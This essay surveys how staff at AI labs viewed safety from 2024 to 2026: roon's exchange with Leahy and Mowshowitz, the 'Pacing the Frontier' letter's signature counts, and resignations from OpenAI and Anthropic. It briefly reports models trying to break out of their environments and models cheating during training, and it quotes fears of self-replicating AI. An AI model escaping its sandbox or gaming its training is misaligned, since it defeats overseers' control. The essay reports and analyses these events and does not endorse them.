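Bengio has his own interest here, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and the letter says LawZero needs "people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. But people who leave a lab don't have to work for him. Joe Benton had already left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every company to spend too little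 on safety. He published it the same week that another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives", as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune.

Christiano and Bengio agree that the danger is serious and that the companies aren't ready for it. They disagree about whether a worried person inside a company changes what it does or mainly helps it continue. The answer may depend on the job. A committee member who can block a release has a better case for being there than a researcher whose safety work helps the next model ship on time. But the committee presumably relies on OpenAI's staff for much of what it knows about the models. If the staff who share Bengio's worries take his advice, Christiano will have to rely on staff who don't share them.

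## What the exchange shows about attitudes inside AI labs

Roon's posts in the 2024 exchange contain very little news from inside OpenAI, although many readers treated them as inside news and Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, calls roon an "extremely-unofficial company representative". Roon describes how the company handled a safety concern only once, in a two-sentence remark that he had taken his worries about releases to leadership and had been "wrong to worry" each time.

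### "Wrong to worry"

Mowshowitz presumed that OpenAI had dealt with these worries, but wrote that roon was right to raise them, because "you want most such concerns you express to turn out fine." This is a better view than roon's, because a worry can be reasonable even if the release goes well. Suppose each of five releases had a one in ten chance of going badly. All five would still go well 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and somebody who had worried about every one would seem to have been wrong five times in a row. Roon doesn't say how many times he went to leadership.

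Leahy thought roon's reassurance was itself a sign that roon had been captured by a culture whose members knew his weak points. But Leahy did not know what the leaders had told roon, and almost any evidence would fit his theory. If the leaders had brushed roon off and he had stayed, Leahy could have called that submission even more confidently.

To choose between the two readings, an outsider would need to know which system worried roon, what he thought it might do, what the leaders said, and whether they changed anything before the release. Roon shares none of this, and he may not have been free to.

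Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, had a very different experience of the same leadership. He resigned two months after the post. According to Fortune (2024), he said that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This doesn't refute roon. Leike wanted the company to change its priorities, which is much harder than answering an employee's question about one release, so leaders who were good at answering such questions could easily have been bad at making the changes he wanted.

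Roon also told Leahy that during the November 2023 crisis he had reminded people "not to throw the baby out with the bath water", because alignment research is vital. Mowshowitz called this "a scary thing for him to report having to do", though he had expected it. If staff blamed safety advocates for nearly destroying the company, they might well turn against safety research too. But roon didn't specify which people he reminded, and if he meant his followers on X, the remark is not evidence about OpenAI.

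### Leahy's San Francisco

Leahy also argued that the culture around the labs rewards conformity. San Francisco outwardly admires lone rebels who seek legendary power, he wrote, but underneath it "hyper-optimizes for conformity and selling your soul", with the devil offering an "anxiety free, docile life" in return.

This is Leahy's opinion, and his reasoning is dubious. He says that anyone who insists too hard on being one thing is probably the opposite deep down. By that rule, people in a city who loudly praised obedience would probably be secretly rebellious.

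He illustrates the theory with a story about researchers at a leading lab who became depressed about AGI, took LSD in the desert and came home feeling much better, without confronting their chief executive. He tells readers to consider the story "completely fictional and illustrative", then hints that its source is easy to find in Berkeley. Because he doesn't identify the source, the story can't be used as evidence.

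Mowshowitz called the portrait "a very good attempt" to identify part of what bothers him about San Francisco. His evidence is how he feels when he visits, but he feels at home in New York, and plenty of people who do would dislike San Francisco for reasons unrelated to AI. He also says he always has excellent conversations there, which is somewhat at odds with the idea that the city has taken everybody's soul.

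### Capabilities and alignment

Roon didn't say what should replace the "capabilities vs alignment framing" that he rejected. Mowshowitz's substitute, asking whether a project improves control and understanding faster than raw ability, is hard to apply. For example, a tool that shows engineers why a model made a mistake would help them both control the model and build a stronger one. Even if the tool is called "alignment", someone deciding whether it is worth building has to estimate both effects, and nobody has a good unit for measuring them.

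A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post agreed that it was wrong to picture alignment and capabilities as "two progress bars". People may be unable to control a system they don't understand, so the two could be a single task. But the commenter doubted that lab staff had thought this through. In the commenter's view, the typical developer wants something that "works at all" and spends little time making it understandable. If so, roon could be right about the framing, and his colleagues could still be neglecting the work that would let them control what they build. The commenter gives no examples, though, and may never have worked at a lab.

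Two people from OpenAI and its foundation gave it some support in the summer of 2026. Mo Bavarian, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that a few years earlier he had felt "deep down" that alignment work was premature, because nobody yet knew what AGI would look like, so the work had a high chance of being useless. He now thought it "the most critical thing facing us".

Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, replied that Bavarian's words carried weight because he had done core capabilities work at OpenAI for many years. Shavit added that, as far as he knew, only about 20 people out of more than 1,000 were working on the critical projects to align and control AI that can improve itself. He said that OpenAI had long discussed moving most of its researchers to such work but still hadn't done it, and that it couldn't hire fast enough to close the gap.

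Shavit's count is deliberately narrow. In the passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Shavit excludes finding the latest model's favourite way of cheating and building a dataset to stop it. He thinks this work helps a company ship next month's model while the underlying problem gets bigger. He would count a study of whether a model still cheats after researchers have removed every opportunity to cheat from its training. A manager who counted the quick repairs as alignment work would get a much larger number than 20, so roon had a point about the labels, although they don't change what work the researchers do.

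Shavit expected the shift to happen only if enough researchers pushed for it "with their voices and feet." This differs sharply from roon's claim in 2024 that he felt no control. Shavit also assumed that many researchers would want to push for the shift.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, offered the best chance to find out how many lab employees shared roon's views. It asks the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing AI development, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down now.

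The letter doesn't specify the tools or when to use them, and it doesn't mention extinction. Mowshowitz, who endorsed it, thought this vagueness was wise because it let people sign without agreeing on how bad things might get.

The total rose quickly. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a plain-text copy of the list, counted 1,134 signers on the first day. Mowshowitz had 1,224 the day after, and Willison (2026) gave 1,324 on 2 August. Andrew Trask worked out the shares by company on the first evening, in figures that Mowshowitz reproduces:

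| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These percentages are rough. LinkedIn's totals depend on what people put in their profiles and include recruiters and salespeople. Trask counted signatures by searching the page for each company's name, which would also pick up signers who mentioned a company in their comments. The Google figure also seems to divide signers from anywhere in Google, including at least one from its cloud business, by the number of people at DeepMind alone, so DeepMind's true share was probably lower.

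The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI partly reflects people leaving OpenAI for other companies. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had complained that resignations had decimated its AGI safety staff. The article named ten people who had left, including Leike and Sutskever. At least five of the ten signed the 2026 letter from other companies, three of them from Anthropic. Some of the five may have left for reasons unrelated to safety, but their signatures count toward other companies' totals, while OpenAI's 3.3% covers only people who stayed or joined later.

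Roon signed the letter. He said he had used his real name and that the organizers decided it would be "cooler" to list him as roon. Going by the percentages, he was in a small minority at OpenAI, but he was agreeing with his management. The company's chief scientist, chief research officer and head of safety also signed, and OpenAI endorsed the letter, although Altman didn't sign.

That makes the signatures harder to interpret. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the letter told everyone at these companies that favouring a slowdown was "executive-suite-approved". An OpenAI engineer needed little courage to sign a letter that the company's chief scientist had also signed. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. The people who didn't sign may have disagreed, or may not have heard about the letter on its first day.

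The signers also disagreed with one another, as The Decoder pointed out. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must together slow "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" to survive. His colleague Dylan Moore, who works on robotics, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". At Anthropic, Drake Thomas estimated a roughly 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction or worse, while Jeremy Hadfield didn't believe the current pace was dangerous yet.

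Mowshowitz took the letter as unmistakable proof that many lab employees expect AI research to speed up soon and are "terrified" of what comes next. Some obviously are, but the letter's wording can't show how many. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, described their views more mildly. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports him saying that "they don't want a pause" but are concerned about how the technology is advancing.

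### Roon's alarm in 2026

Roon had become one of the letter's more frightened signers. A week before it came out, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face hack, which alarmed people inside and outside the labs.

In an August post quoted in Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*, roon explained why such incidents made him "freak out". He said the damage so far was much smaller than the technology's benefits. But he was scared because, he said, these systems are better understood as "potentially self-replicating life-like forms" that could turn into digital infections, and the harm they can do will grow with their intelligence.

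Roon's objection to e/acc in 2024 had also been about replicators, so this fear was only partly new. At the time, though, he believed models weren't trying to break out of their environments, and he changed his mind when they did. Leahy had wanted better reasoning from him, and this change was a sensible response to evidence. Roon still thought the technology was very valuable and still worked at OpenAI.

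He had also kept his religious streak. He wrote that summer that a planet goes through a machine intelligence singularity only once, and that living through it "bodes poorly in some ways". When someone told him he sounded like a religious fanatic, he replied, "I am a religious fanatic, thank you for noticing".

### Two people who left

Jacob Coxon signed the same letter as roon and quit Anthropic six weeks later. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) put the audience for his posts about it at 100 million. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly.

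Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, outsiders who rely on public statements will underestimate how worried these people are. He thought others keep building for a different reason, and wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized" what is at stake. Outsiders cannot check what his colleagues told him privately, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was staying there, supported him in public. According to Axios, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence.

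David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned about a month after Coxon. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes Robinson's essay in *The Atlantic*. Robinson says that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" but that this approach no longer works now that its systems are so capable. He calls his former colleagues smart and hardworking, but he thinks the company rushes from launch to launch without taking enough care. He wants AI companies to plan slowly and build layers of backup, as nuclear power plants do, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving how it monitors its models.

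Leahy had told roon that his managers were probably perfectly nice people who passed on demands that came from a bad culture. Robinson makes much the same complaint without the talk of demons, and he names practices that OpenAI could change. Robinson's account is also compatible with roon's, because OpenAI's leaders could give every worried employee a thoughtful answer and still launch too quickly.

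### Who speaks in public

Roon, the signers and the people who resigned all chose to speak, so they aren't a random sample of lab employees. People who resign in public probably have stronger objections than most of their colleagues, while an employee who posts for years under a well-known pseudonym probably has views his employer can tolerate. Combining the two groups' views wouldn't show what the average employee thinks. By Trask's count, about 25,000 of the 26,000 people at the three companies had not signed, and most of them have never said publicly whether they think their work is dangerous.

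Roon is an especially difficult source to rely on, partly because he jokes and deletes posts. He also can't share what OpenAI keeps confidential, which may include the details that would make his account useful.

Roon's posts are good evidence against sweeping claims about lab employees, because a single exception disproves a claim such as "everyone building AGI in 2024 was an accelerationist who despised safety research." To learn what most of his colleagues believed, someone would have had to ask them, preferably in an anonymous survey that their employer didn't run.
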